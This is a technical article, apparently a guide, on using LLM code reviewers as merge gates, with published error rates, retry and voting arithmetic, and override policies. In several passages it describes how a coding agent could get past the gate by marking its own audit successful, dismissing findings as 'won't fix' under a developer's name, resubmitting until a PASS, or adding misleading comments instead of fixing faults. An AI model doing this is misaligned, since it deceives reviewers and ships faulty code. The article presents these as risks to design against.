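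Git makes a revised change fairly easy to detect, because every commit has an identifier computed from its contents. The gate stores that identifier with the verdict and accepts the verdict only if the identifier matches that of the newest commit. GitHub already does this for required checks, which have to pass on the latest commit. GitLab rejects an outside service's answer if it refers to an older commit.

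GitHub dismisses old approvals after the diff changes only if an administrator has turned that option on. GitHub says that new commits cancel Copilot's approval "just like a human reviewer's", so a team should probably check the option before relying on this. GitLab cancels a scheduled automatic merge when new commits arrive. But it gives merge request pipelines priority over branch pipelines, so an old success in a merge request pipeline can override a newer failure in a branch pipeline. If a team runs its audit only in branch pipelines, a change could merge even though it failed the audit.

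The main branch changes too. The invoice page might call a shared function that another pull request rewrites after the audit, which would change the page's behaviour without changing its commit. Bernstein describes a related failure in which six pull requests kept cancelling one another's test runs, and the only passing results belonged to commits that never merged. The project's remedy was a merge queue, which reruns the tests on the combined code. A team could also rerun the audit in the queue, at extra cost, or at least repeat it when files that the page depends on have changed on the main branch.

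These conditions go in front of the earlier decision rule:

```
admit(report, newest_commit):
    if there is no readable report:              return SHIP_GATE_DENIED ("no verdict")
    if report.commit is not newest_commit:       return SHIP_GATE_DENIED ("old commit")
    if a required reviewer did not finish:       return SHIP_GATE_DENIED ("incomplete")
    otherwise apply decision()
```

### How earlier findings carry over

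Repeat audits are routine. Cloudflare's system reviewed the average merge request 2.7 times. Some tools make repeats optional. If a team sets Anthropic's service to run once, when a pull request opens, later commits get no automatic review. By default, Cursor's reviewer examines only what has changed since its previous review, which saves money but could miss a fault caused by a new line interacting with an old one. It also uses a fingerprint of the diff to recognise and skip one it has already reviewed on the developer's machine. It withholds `success` while any of its earlier comments remain unresolved, even if the latest commit is clean.

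Cloudflare gives its coordinator the full text of the last review, the earlier comments and whether anyone has resolved them. If the developer has fixed a problem, the coordinator leaves it out of the new report and the system closes its comment thread. Unfixed problems stay in the report. If a person has marked a finding as resolved, the coordinator accepts that unless the problem has become materially worse.

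A developer can also reply to a finding. If the reply is "I disagree", the coordinator considers the developer's reasons and either closes the thread or argues back. If it is "won't fix" or "acknowledged", the coordinator treats the finding as resolved. The published rule makes no exception for critical findings. Read literally, it would let the author of the invoice page dismiss the missing ownership check by replying "won't fix", and a coding agent could do the same if it can post comments under the developer's name. Cloudflare may have safeguards that it hasn't described, but a team copying the rule should at least require a second person to agree before a critical finding is dismissed.

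Anthropic's service ignores replies, and a developer dismisses a finding by resolving its thread. GitHub now lets developers give a reason when they resolve a Copilot comment, which would help a team later identify mistaken dismissals.

### Overrides

Sometimes a team needs to merge a change the gate has not approved, for example to repair a service that customers can't use. At Cloudflare, a human reviewer can comment "break glass", and the system approves the change whatever the models found. It looks for this comment before the review starts, so the override still works when the model provider is down, and the company can count how often people use it.

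Cloudflare's engineers overrode the gate 288 times across 48,095 merge requests in 30 days, or 0.6%. Cloudflare calls this the metric it is proudest of. The low rate suggests that the gate rarely obstructed engineers badly enough for them to override it, but it is weak evidence of whether the gate's verdicts were right.

One reason is that the override rate is a share of all merge requests, most of which were probably never blocked and so needed no override. The 288 overrides would equal about 30% of the blocked changes if the gate blocked 2% of merge requests, and about 3% if it blocked 20%. These block rates are made up, because Cloudflare hasn't published the number of blocked changes. Some overrides may also have come before any verdict.

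The count of overrides excludes false acceptances, because nobody overrides a gate that let their change through. It may also miss many false rejections. A developer facing a wrong finding can reply "won't fix", or make a harmless edit because that is quicker than arguing. An override doesn't prove the verdict wrong, since an engineer may accept a real fault for a day to end an outage. To measure accuracy, a team would have to examine a sample of overridden, blocked and approved changes and decide which verdicts were correct.

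An override is also a kind of approval, so it should apply to only one commit and record who made it and why. Otherwise a "break glass" comment meant for an urgent one-line repair might also allow whatever the agent pushes next to merge. Cloudflare doesn't say whether its override expires.

Other ways of bypassing a gate may leave no such comment. On GitHub, administrators can bypass branch protection by default, and any person or program with write access can set the status of any check. A coding agent with that access could mark its own audit as successful. Administrators can prevent both kinds of bypass by applying the rules to themselves and naming the one app whose audit result GitHub should accept.

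## How often does a model reviewer pass faulty code or reject sound code?

To measure false acceptance and false rejection, researchers need code whose correctness they already know. They usually take a programming task, collect a correct solution and a faulty one, show the model one of them, and ask whether that code meets the requirement. They can't tell how often an auditor is wrong from an override rate like Cloudflare's.

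The results depend heavily on the kind of code. Models mostly err by rejecting correct code when they review short, self-contained functions. Patches to real software projects are more like the changes a merge gate receives, and several 2026 models accepted 40% or more of the faulty ones.

### Short functions with known answers

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) uses over 700 small Python tasks from three public sets, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Jin and Chen paired each task's plain-language description with a correct solution and a faulty one, for a total of over 1,400 pieces of code. Most of the faults are artificial, such as a wrong operator, a wrong value or a missing step in otherwise working code.

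Five models judged the code: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B. None of them could run it. Jin and Chen used three prompts:

- **Direct**: does the code meet the requirement, yes or no?
- **Explain**: the same question, followed by a short explanation of the answer
- **Full**: the same question, followed, if the answer is no, by an explanation and a corrected version

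The table gives the results for two of the models, with Jin and Chen's "false positives" and "false negatives" restated as false acceptances and false rejections.

| Model and prompt | HumanEval, false acceptance | HumanEval, false rejection | MBPP, false acceptance | MBPP, false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | 2.44% | 26.2% | 6.57% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, explain | 1.21% | 34.1% | 6.94% | 55.7% |
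| Claude Sonnet 4.5, full | 0.61% | 36.0% | 5.44% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 2.44% | 26.2% | 3.70% | 35.9% |
| GPT-4o, explain | 0.00% | 58.5% | 0.00% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o, full | 0.00% | 73.2% | near zero | 87.9% |

With the direct prompt on HumanEval, Claude and GPT-4o each accepted 2.44% of the faulty versions and rejected 26.2% of the correct ones. The acceptance rate represents only four faulty functions, and a fifth would have raised it to about 3%. The rejection rate is more reliable because it represents 43 correct functions. On QuixBugs, with the same prompt, Claude rejected 40% of the correct programs and GPT-4o rejected 35%.

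Llama rejected 74.7% of the correct MBPP functions under the direct prompt, while Mistral accepted 40% of the faulty QuixBugs programs.

Adding the two error rates together quickly shows whether a reviewer can tell good code from bad. A perfect reviewer would total zero, and one that accepted code at random would total 100, whatever share it accepted. If it accepted 30% of everything, for example, it would accept 30% of the faulty code and reject 70% of the sound code. With the direct prompt, Claude's total is about 29 on HumanEval and 65 on MBPP. When Llama had to explain its answers on MBPP, it accepted only 0.38% of the faulty functions, but mainly because it rejected nearly everything, including 91.9% of the correct functions. Its total is 92.

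### How the prompt changes the errors

Asking the reviewer for explanations and fixes often made it accept less faulty code but reject more correct code. The effect was largest for GPT-4o. On MBPP, switching from the direct prompt to the full one cut its false acceptances from 19 to almost none but raised its false rejections from 184 to 451, which is about 14 more correct functions rejected for each additional faulty one caught. Half of the code in this test was faulty. If only a tenth had been, the same error rates would have meant well over 100 extra false rejections for each additional faulty function caught.

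Claude's rates mostly moved in the same direction, but by much less. Mistral was an exception on HumanEval. When it had to explain its answers, its false acceptance rate rose from 6.71% to 14.6% and its false rejection rate fell from 35.9% to 31.1%.

Despite this, a team should probably still ask an auditor for reasons. Jin and Chen's prompts ask for the verdict first, and a model writes its answer from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't influence it.

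*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether models review code more accurately when they give the reason before the verdict, using designs in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. For three models that normally gave short answers, putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. Telling them to trace the logic step by step, while still giving the verdict first, tripled the length of their answers but didn't improve accuracy. Making both changes raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points, mostly because the models rejected correct code less often. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%.

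The order of verdict and reasoning may not fully explain Jin and Chen's result. In Mahmud's test, asking for more reasoning after the verdict lowered accuracy by only about 1 point, whereas Jin and Chen's full prompt nearly tripled GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, because it explains what to do only if the answer is "NO", which could suggest that "NO" is the expected answer. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a prompt can imply stricter review criteria than the task sets.

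A merge gate should have the auditor write its findings before any verdict. A gate that uses ordinary code to compute the verdict from the findings already does this.

### Why models reject correct code

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations of wrong rejections by the main reason the model gave.

| Reason the model gave | Share of wrong rejections |
|---|---|
| The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 48.2% |
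| The code breaks a requirement that the description does not contain | 14.1% |
| The code is off by one or mishandles a boundary | 13.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the model has misread | 11.7% |
| All other reasons | 12.8% |

In the largest group of false rejections, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would make the code fail. Complaints about style or speed were rare. The false rejections therefore take more work to resolve, because a developer can dismiss a complaint about naming at a glance but has to investigate a reported logic error. Jin and Chen suggest requiring the model to cite the requirement the code violates and give an input that produces the wrong output. They also cut false rejections sharply by running the models' proposed fixes, which a reviewer without tools can't do.

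Mahmud read the rejections of sound Verilog and found similar causes. Models misapplied the language's rules, flagged legal syntax as errors, and invented requirements for timing or how a circuit should reset.

The published false rejection rates may be somewhat too high, because some of the rejections counted as wrong may be defensible. Jin and Chen count each benchmark's own solution as correct, but they point out that a short description can allow more than one behaviour. A model that rejects the official solution because it read the description differently still counts as wrong.

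### Explanations that contradict the verdict

Jin and Chen also had GPT-4o check whether each model's explanation supported its verdict. On MBPP, it found 60 of Claude's explanations contradictory or unclear under the explain prompt and 89 under the full prompt. For its own explanations, the counts were 10 and 17. Longer answers did not always raise the count, since Gemini's fell from 141 to 97.

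For a merge gate, the direction of a contradiction between verdict and explanation matters more than the number of contradictions. When GPT-4o contradicted itself, it usually rejected the code and then described it as correct (93% of 61 cases). When Gemini contradicted itself, it usually accepted the code and then described a defect in it (88% of 147 cases). In the second case, a gate that uses only the verdict would merge the code despite the described defect.

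Mahmud found 15 answers in which a model gave its verdict, then worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. In one, Gemma 4 labelled a circuit correct and then wrote that the specification required a different logic operation. When the models gave their reasoning before the verdict, they got all 15 right.

A model can correctly reject faulty code but give the wrong explanation. GPT-4o compared the models' explanations for their correct rejections with the known bugs. The explanations matched the symptom in over 90% of cases but the type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and the benchmark. Claude's explanations matched the type of bug in 65% of cases on HumanEval.

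Neither figure quite measures whether the explanation would help a developer. Matching the symptom is easy, because most bugs cause "incorrect output", while requiring the same bug type can be too strict. In one of Jin and Chen's examples, a function that counts digits stops its loop at the wrong number. The model's explanation points to the faulty loop condition, and a developer could have fixed the bug from it. It still counts as a mismatch because it calls the problem missing logic instead of a wrong value.

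Mahmud's audit used a more useful measure, checking whether the explanation named the real defect. It did in 94% of 1,309 correct detections. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained only 41% of them. Two models judged these explanations, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked the ones labelled false. This procedure is stronger than Jin and Chen's, which relied on a single model judge that also had to assess its own explanations.

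### Newer models and real mistakes

Jin and Chen's results are limited because the functions are short and have no surrounding project, most of the bugs are artificial, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Mahmud's test is the closest follow-up with newer models. It uses 114 pairs of Verilog designs, each with one correct and one faulty design, and 97 of the faulty designs contain mistakes that a code-writing model actually made. A simulator confirmed that each correct design passed its tests and each faulty one failed. Twelve models reviewed the designs without running them, and the table shows results for seven of these models.

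| Model | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

False rejection is common among the twelve models, which together rejected 325 correct designs and missed 59 faulty ones. Frequent false rejection is avoidable, though, because the best of these models rarely reject correct code. A newer or larger model isn't always better. GPT-5.4 rejected more than a quarter of the correct designs, so a team would have to measure the error rates of the model it intends to use.

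A team also shouldn't base merge decisions on the model's reported confidence without testing whether it matches the model's accuracy. In Mahmud's test, the models that gave the shortest answers reported near-certainty but were wrong between a sixth and a third of the time. Gemma 4 reported full confidence on 224 of 228 designs, but its accuracy was 79%.

Mahmud also compared artificial bugs with real ones, using 42 designs that each had a version with one small deliberate change and a version with a model's real mistake. Across all twelve models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. Mahmud tentatively suggests that a deliberate change leaves one visibly wrong symbol, while a model's mistake sits inside code that the model generated to look right. If the same is true of Python, Jin and Chen's false acceptance rates probably underestimate the rate for the code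 that a gate receives.

Still, Mahmud's designs are only 6 to 134 lines long, and most come from a public set that the models may have seen in training. Reviewing a pull request is harder, because the reviewer has to judge how a change affects a project it sees only in part.

### Patches to real projects

The studies closest to a working merge gate use SWE-bench Verified and similar benchmarks. In these, a coding agent writes patches to resolve real issues from open-source Python projects. Researchers then run tests that the agent never sees to check whether each patch worked, and compare the results with the reviewer's verdicts.

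*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested three model reviewers on patches that 35 coding agents wrote for 250 issues. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40.0% of the failed patches, Gemini 3.5 Flash 65.7% and GPT-5 mini 66.0%. These rates are many times higher than those for short functions.

The rates also varied with the agent that wrote the patch. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's. Reviewers generally accepted a larger share of the failed patches from agents that could solve more issues, even in comparisons on the same issues (correlations of 0.76 to 0.87). A better coding agent makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones seem harder to spot. The auditor's false acceptance rate could therefore rise if a team upgrades its coding agent but keeps the same auditor.

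Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, also measured rejections of working patches. They collected 360 issues, each with one working patch and one failing patch. Each reviewer saw the issue, the patch and 40 lines of code around each edit, but had no tools, and estimated the probability that the patch would fail. A program then used some of the issues to adjust these estimates. On the remaining 200 issues, it refused any patch whose adjusted probability of failure was 50% or more.

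Kudum and colleagues report the overall results, from which the two error rates follow. For GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex tool, the false acceptance rate *a* and the false rejection rate *r* add up to 0.695, and the reviewer accepted 59.2% of all patches. Since half the patches were faulty:

```
a + r = 0.695
(a + 1 − r) / 2 = 0.592,   so   a − r = 0.184
a ≈ 0.44,   r ≈ 0.255
```

The best of the four reviewers accepted about 44% of the failing patches and rejected about 25.5% of the working ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's two error rates add up to 98.5%, barely better than the 100% expected from random guessing.

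Kudum and colleagues also told the reviewers that accepting a failing patch would be ten times as bad as refusing a working one. This should have lowered the risk of failure at which they refused a patch from 50% to about 9%, but it should not have changed their estimates of that risk, because the patches were the same. The estimates moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, and for three of the four reviewers they tended to move down. Under the 10-to-1 weighting, all four reviewers did worse than if they had refused every patch. A team that wants a stricter gate should probably set the threshold in the gate's code and keep the weighting out of the prompt.

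All these figures depend on the hidden tests being right. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) examined tasks whose tests seemed to demand more than the issue stated. The researchers had a model loosen the tests to accept other reasonable fixes, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests. Depending on the version of the procedure, 49% or 61% now passed. Looser tests will always pass more patches, and up to 29% also passed in a control group. The researchers also chose tasks and patches where a mistake in the tests was likely, so these percentages don't apply to failed patches in general. But some of the "false acceptances" above were probably correct verdicts on working patches.

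The tests can also be too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests. They could ask for changes because a patch didn't work, broke other code or was badly written. Counting such patches as sound because they pass the tests would hide some false acceptances. So GPT-6 Sol's 40% could overestimate or underestimate how often it would pass a patch that a maintainer would refuse.

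Several things could explain why reviewers are lenient with patches but strict with short functions. A fault in a patch may depend on code that the reviewer hasn't seen, while a short function contains everything needed to judge it. A failed patch is usually a capable agent's attempt at a correct one. The studies also used different models and prompts, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with the code. Even so, a team shouldn't expect its gate to match the 2.44% from HumanEval.

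### Benchmarks that score comments

Many benchmarks use real pull requests, but most score a reviewer's comments rather than its verdict. Their main measures are precision, the share of reported findings that are real problems, and recall, the share of real problems that the reviewer reports. F1 combines the two into one number that is high only when both are high. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) also reports a version of F1 in which a critical finding counts eight times as much as a low-severity one.

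*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. Human reviewers had asked for substantial changes in half of them. The best combination of tool and model, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 16.65%, a recall of 23.18% and an F1 of 19.38%. It made about one unfounded comment per pull request. Its recall was higher, at 41%, for problems that affect what the software does.

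These poor results are partly due to the scoring. The answer key consists of changes that human reviewers requested. Fewer than a third of them concern how the software behaves, and the rest mostly concern structure and maintainability. If a model reports a real bug that the reviewers missed, the report counts as a false alarm, although Zeng and colleagues removed pull requests in which they could trace a later fix to a missed problem. The models also date from 2025.

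Martian's newer Code Review Bench launched on 26 February 2026, according to Eisenkot (2026) in *Baz #1 in Precision in independent Code Review Bench*. According to Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks*, one part compares tools' comments with 173 reference comments on 50 pull requests, and the other observes how developers respond to review tools on public projects. The second part covers over 200,000 pull requests, according to Kilo. Developers' responses are useful evidence, but developers sometimes act on a bad comment or ignore a good one.

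CodeRabbit had the highest F1 on Martian's leaderboard in early March 2026, at 51.2%, according to *CodeRabbitが、初の独立系AIコードレビューベンチマークで首位を獲得* (Nakatsugawa, 2026), which CodeRabbit published. Baz announced that it was first in precision, and Kilo announced that it was first among open-source tools. Martian is independent of these companies, but each company chose which results to advertise.

The software around the model also affects how well it reviews code. In *OpenCodeReview*'s results on 200 pull requests with 1,505 expert-verified comments, the same model had an F1 of 25.10% in the OpenCodeReview system and 11.57% in Claude Code. OpenCodeReview's developers ran this comparison themselves. *CR-Bench*, which focuses on tasks where false alarms are harmful, reports that review agents can produce a lot of noise for each useful finding.

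| Benchmark or study | Material | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWR-Bench | 1,000 pull requests | Comments |
| Martian's Code Review Bench | 50 pull requests, plus developers' responses on public projects | Comments |
| OpenCodeReview's test | 200 pull requests | Comments |
| Jin and Chen | Over 700 pairs of short programs | Verdicts |
| Mahmud | 114 pairs of chip designs | Verdicts, with an audit of explanations |
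| *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* | Patches for 250 issues | Verdicts |
| Kudum and colleagues | 720 patches | Risk estimates and verdicts |

A merge gate's error rates can't be calculated from the precision and recall of the reviewer's comments. Ten unfounded critical comments on one sound pull request wrongly block one change, while ten spread across ten sound pull requests wrongly block ten, yet precision is the same in both cases. Similarly, a reviewer that finds one of three serious bugs in a change has a recall of 33% but still blocks the change.

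*MathlibPR* (2026) is an exception because it uses real pull requests and scores verdicts. Models judge whether a contribution to Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics, is ready to merge. DeepSeek and Codex judged the large majority of contributions ready and almost never judged one not ready, although half the contributions in Codex's sample weren't ready. This is another case of model reviewers rarely rejecting code, but the result may not carry over to ordinary software because Mathlib's own reviewers have demanding standards particular to the project.

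Records of reviews in daily use don't show how often a model reviewer passes faulty code or rejects sound code. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 pull requests that an AI agent had written and an AI tool had reviewed. They could count the comments and time the reviews, but they had no labels showing which reviews were right.

### What the rates mean for 1,000 changes

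Test sets are usually half faulty, but most changes that reach a gate are presumably sound, so many of its refusals can be wrong, as in the made-up example in the first section. If *f* is the share of changes that are faulty, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, then:

```
share of refusals that are right = f(1 − a) / [ f(1 − a) + (1 − f)r ]
```

Suppose 1,000 changes reach a gate and 10% of them are faulty. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rates on HumanEval, the gate passes about 2 of the 100 faulty changes and rejects the other 98, along with about 236 of the 900 sound ones. Only about 29% of its rejections are therefore correct. The table shows the same calculation for other error rates and shares of faulty changes.

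| Source of the rates | Faulty changes per 1,000 | Faulty changes passed | Sound changes refused | Refusals that are right | Passed changes that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval | 100 | 2 | 236 | 29% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval | 20 | under 1 | 257 | 7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex on project patches | 100 | 44 | 230 | 20% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex on project patches | 300 | 132 | 179 | 48% | 20% |
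| Claude Haiku 5.5 on Verilog | 100 | 4 | 16 | 86% | 0.4% |

The reviewer has the same error rates in the first two rows. As the code gets better, a larger share of the refusals is wrong, because there are fewer faults to find and more sound changes to refuse by mistake. A team that improves its coding agent or its earlier checks might therefore find its auditor more annoying, even if the auditor is as accurate as before.

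The third row is probably the most relevant to a gate on pull requests, and its results are discouraging. Four in five of the changes the gate rejects are sound, and it lowers the share of faulty changes only from 10% to about 6%. The last row shows how much better a gate could be if a reviewer did as well on pull requests as the best reviewers do on small chip designs.

Whether a gate is worth having also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the first row, the gate stops 98 faulty changes and rejects 236 sound ones, so it is worth having if a merged fault does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a false rejection. In the third row, it stops 56 faulty changes and rejects 230 sound ones, so a merged fault would have to do about 4.1 times as much harm.

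Many teams would accept either ratio, since investigating a false alarm may take minutes and repairing a fault in a live service can take days. But this depends on developers continuing to investigate refusals after four out of five have been wrong. If they start overriding refusals out of habit, some of those 56 faulty changes will merge anyway.

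## Would the same change get the same verdict twice, and does a second reviewer help?

An LLM auditor can pass a commit on one run and fail the same commit on the next. An error rate doesn't reveal this because it averages over many changes and doesn't show whether the verdict on any one of them would repeat. This matters for a merge gate because a coding agent that gets a FAIL can keep trying until it gets a PASS. A team that doubts a single verdict can also request more.

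### Why verdicts vary

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random based on those probabilities, so two runs can diverge early and end in different verdicts. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software take the most probable token every time, but some variation remains. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured this variation and listed likely causes from earlier research, but didn't test them. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can affect how the hardware rounds numbers and, in some models, which parts of the network handle a token. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen.

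An auditor with tools also chooses which files to open, and each choice affects the next. On the invoice page, one run might follow the database query and notice that nothing checks who owns the invoice. Another might start with the page layout and run out of time before reaching the query. This could plausibly cause runs to disagree, but the studies below don't measure it separately.

Model updates change verdicts too. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 each ranked the same ten models, they disagreed on the order of about 5 of the 45 possible pairs. A team can pin its auditor to a fixed version, but only while the provider still offers it. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one became unavailable on the cloud platform during the study.

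Small edits to the code may also change the verdict, even if the program behaves as before. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026) tested five tools that revise code in response to review comments, using over 10,000 variants of code from real GitHub reviews. Edits that preserved the code's meaning reduced the tools' consistency by up to 45.3%, and edits in or near the lines under discussion had the most effect. These tools revise code rather than judge it, but an auditor could be similarly sensitive.

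### How often repeated judgements disagree

The study closest to a merge gate is small, and its results are not encouraging. In *VeeReview* (2026), the open model Qwen3 32B scored 19 pull requests three times each under identical conditions. The complete verdict stayed the same for only a third of them. A change in any one part of the verdict counted as a disagreement, but individual parts still changed in 25% of comparisons between runs. The model failed the reliability standard the researchers had set in advance.

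The individual findings vary too. Zeng and colleagues ran one model five times on their benchmark of about 950 known problems, and the model found only 27 of them in all five runs. Some of this variation may be because many of the problems are subjective.

Most other studies ask a model to judge written answers and not code. Their results range widely, partly because they use different models and count disagreement differently:

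- In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model gave the same judgement in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions.
- Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the runs disagreed with the majority. The study chose closely matched answers and shuffled their order between runs, and both choices probably raised the figure.
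- Ayyagari ran four pinned models ten times at temperature zero. On one benchmark, the chance that two runs disagreed was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 15 models. A single run matched the model's own majority verdict between 91.9% and 99.5% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark.

Most of the variation comes from a minority of cases. Over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed its verdict on 87.5% of Ayyagari's comparisons. On the other 12.5%, about two in five pairs of runs disagreed. Yagubyan also found that many questions produced almost no disagreement, while others split the verdicts almost evenly. An auditor will therefore probably give the same verdict each time on most changes but vary on a few borderline ones. Ayyagari found that the instability largely averaged out when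 verdicts were combined to rank models, but a gate doesn't get this benefit because it acts on each verdict separately.

An LLM judge can give consistent verdicts and still judge badly. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B matched its own majority verdict at least 98.7% of the time, which put it among the most consistent models. But swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict in 18.9% of cases on one benchmark and 36.7% on the other.

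### Resubmitting until something passes

Suppose a faulty change has a 5% chance of a PASS on each run, and the runs are independent.

```
chance of at least one PASS in n runs = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

 3 runs:   1 − 0.95^3   ≈ 14%
10 runs:   1 − 0.95^10  ≈ 40%
```

The auditor wrongly approves this change only once in 20 runs, but a gate that allows ten tries and accepts the latest verdict would merge it about 40% of the time.

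An auditor with a false acceptance rate of 5% might have a 5% chance of passing any faulty change on any given run, or it might always pass the same 5% of faulty changes and reject the rest. Retrying helps the agent only in the first case. The middle column below shows a made-up mixture in which 3% of faulty changes always pass, 10% pass on one run in five, and the rest never pass.

| Runs allowed | Every faulty change has a 5% chance | A tenth of faulty changes are borderline | The same 5% always pass |
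|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 12% | 5% |

Ayyagari's results look most like the middle column, so the 40% is probably too pessimistic as an average across faulty changes. But a borderline change in that column has an 89% chance of getting at least one PASS in ten tries.

Retries also let through sound changes that the auditor wrongly rejected the first time. At the 25.5% false rejection rate calculated earlier for GPT-5.5 on project patches, only 1.7% of sound changes would fail three independent runs. A team that forbids retries therefore needs another way for developers to appeal, or it will hold up many sound changes.

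### When the agent revises its work

A coding agent usually edits the code before it resubmits. If the auditor's finding is correct and the agent fixes the problem, the gate has worked and the next PASS is deserved. But the agent can also get a PASS without fixing the fault, by changing whatever made the auditor notice it. If the auditor reports that the invoice page lacks an ownership check, the agent could get a PASS either by adding the check or by adding a comment claiming that the database layer already enforces ownership.

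The chance of a false acceptance may then rise with each attempt. As an invented example, suppose the fault remains but the agent's edits raise the chance of a PASS from 5% on the first attempt to 10%, 20% and then 40% on the next three. The chance of at least one PASS in the four attempts is 59%, compared with 19% if each attempt had a 5% chance. An agent that adapts to the auditor's comments is harder to stop than one that resubmits at random.

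Revision also goes wrong when the auditor blocks a change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) compared security reviewers on 31 pull requests that contained known vulnerabilities. CodeRabbit blocked 24 but identified the vulnerability in only 16. Of the 14 cases in which a necessary check was missing, as on the invoice page, it blocked nine and identified the vulnerability in three. When the review misses the vulnerability, an agent could resolve every comment and resubmit the change with the vulnerability still in place.

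There is little direct evidence on whether review and revision turn faulty code into working code. In *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote patches for 12 GitHub issues and reviewed each other's work. The model that wrote each patch then decided which findings to accept and could revise the patch. In 36 of the 40 runs that finished, the initial patch failed the hidden tests, and all 36 still failed after review. In the other four, the patch passed both before and after review.

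This result is discouraging, but the test was weak. For nine of the 12 issues, the models received only the title, so the patches may have failed because the author model had no description of what to build. The reviewer had no tools and only one turn, with a short output limit. Shakhabov also measured only whether the tests passed, so the reviews may have contained useful findings that the author model rejected or that the tests didn't cover.

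Several limits on retries follow from all this:

- A valid FAIL should stand until the code changes or a person overrides it. The gate should rerun an audit on the same commit only if the verdict is missing or unreadable.
- The gate should count attempts for each task, because an agent can get a new commit identifier by renaming a variable, or a new count by opening another pull request.
- After two or three failed attempts, the change should go to a person. At an independent 5% chance per attempt, a limit of three keeps the risk of a false acceptance below 15%.
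- Each new audit should cover the whole change and cite the code that resolves each earlier finding.

### What a majority vote can fix

Instead of relying on one verdict, a gate can run the auditor three times and follow the majority. If each run has an error rate *p* and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two runs are wrong or all three are:

```
majority error = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

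p =  5%:   about 0.7%
p = 26%:   about 17%
p = 44%:   about 41%
```

A vote helps most when the auditor is already good. At 50% it makes no difference, and above 50% it makes the result worse.

If all three runs instead always miss the same faults, an error rate of 5% stays at 5%, and one of 26% stays at 26%, however many runs the team adds. Even if only 4 of the 5 percentage points come from faults that every run misses, a majority vote lowers the rate only to about 4%.

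The voting rule also affects which kind of error becomes less common. The table uses the rates calculated for GPT-5.5 on project patches. It assumes that runs are independent, so it overstates how much voting helps.

| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| One run decides | 44% | 25.5% |
| The majority of three decides | 41% | 16% |
| All three must return PASS | 8.5% | 59% |
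| One PASS in three is enough | 82% | 1.7% |

The last row is what happens when an agent can resubmit the same code three times, because a single PASS then outweighs two FAILs.

Voting also takes many runs to settle borderline cases. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 votes to reproduce the 50-run majority with 95% probability on average, and 15 for the least stable questions. The majority is only the model's usual verdict, which may still be wrong.

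Salesforce tests its auditor's checks by running them repeatedly before they can block a merge. *How MuleSoft Is Raising the Trust Bar for AI-Generated Code* (Cazalet) describes Golden Gate, which reviews pull requests at the company's MuleSoft business. Golden Gate divides its review into "skills", each of which looks for one kind of risk. During qualification, every skill runs at least three times on the same merged pull requests. Salesforce keeps only the findings that recur in more than half of the runs, then applies other criteria, including a minimum precision.

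The rule filters out findings that appear by chance. A false alarm that arises in 5% of runs passes the three-run rule only about 0.7% of the time. But a real fault that the skill detects in 30% of runs passes only about 22% of the time, so the rule also discards some correct findings. It can't correct errors that every run makes, whether they are missed faults or false alarms. Cazalet describes the rule only as part of qualification, so a live verdict may still come from a single run.

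### Do different models make the same mistakes?

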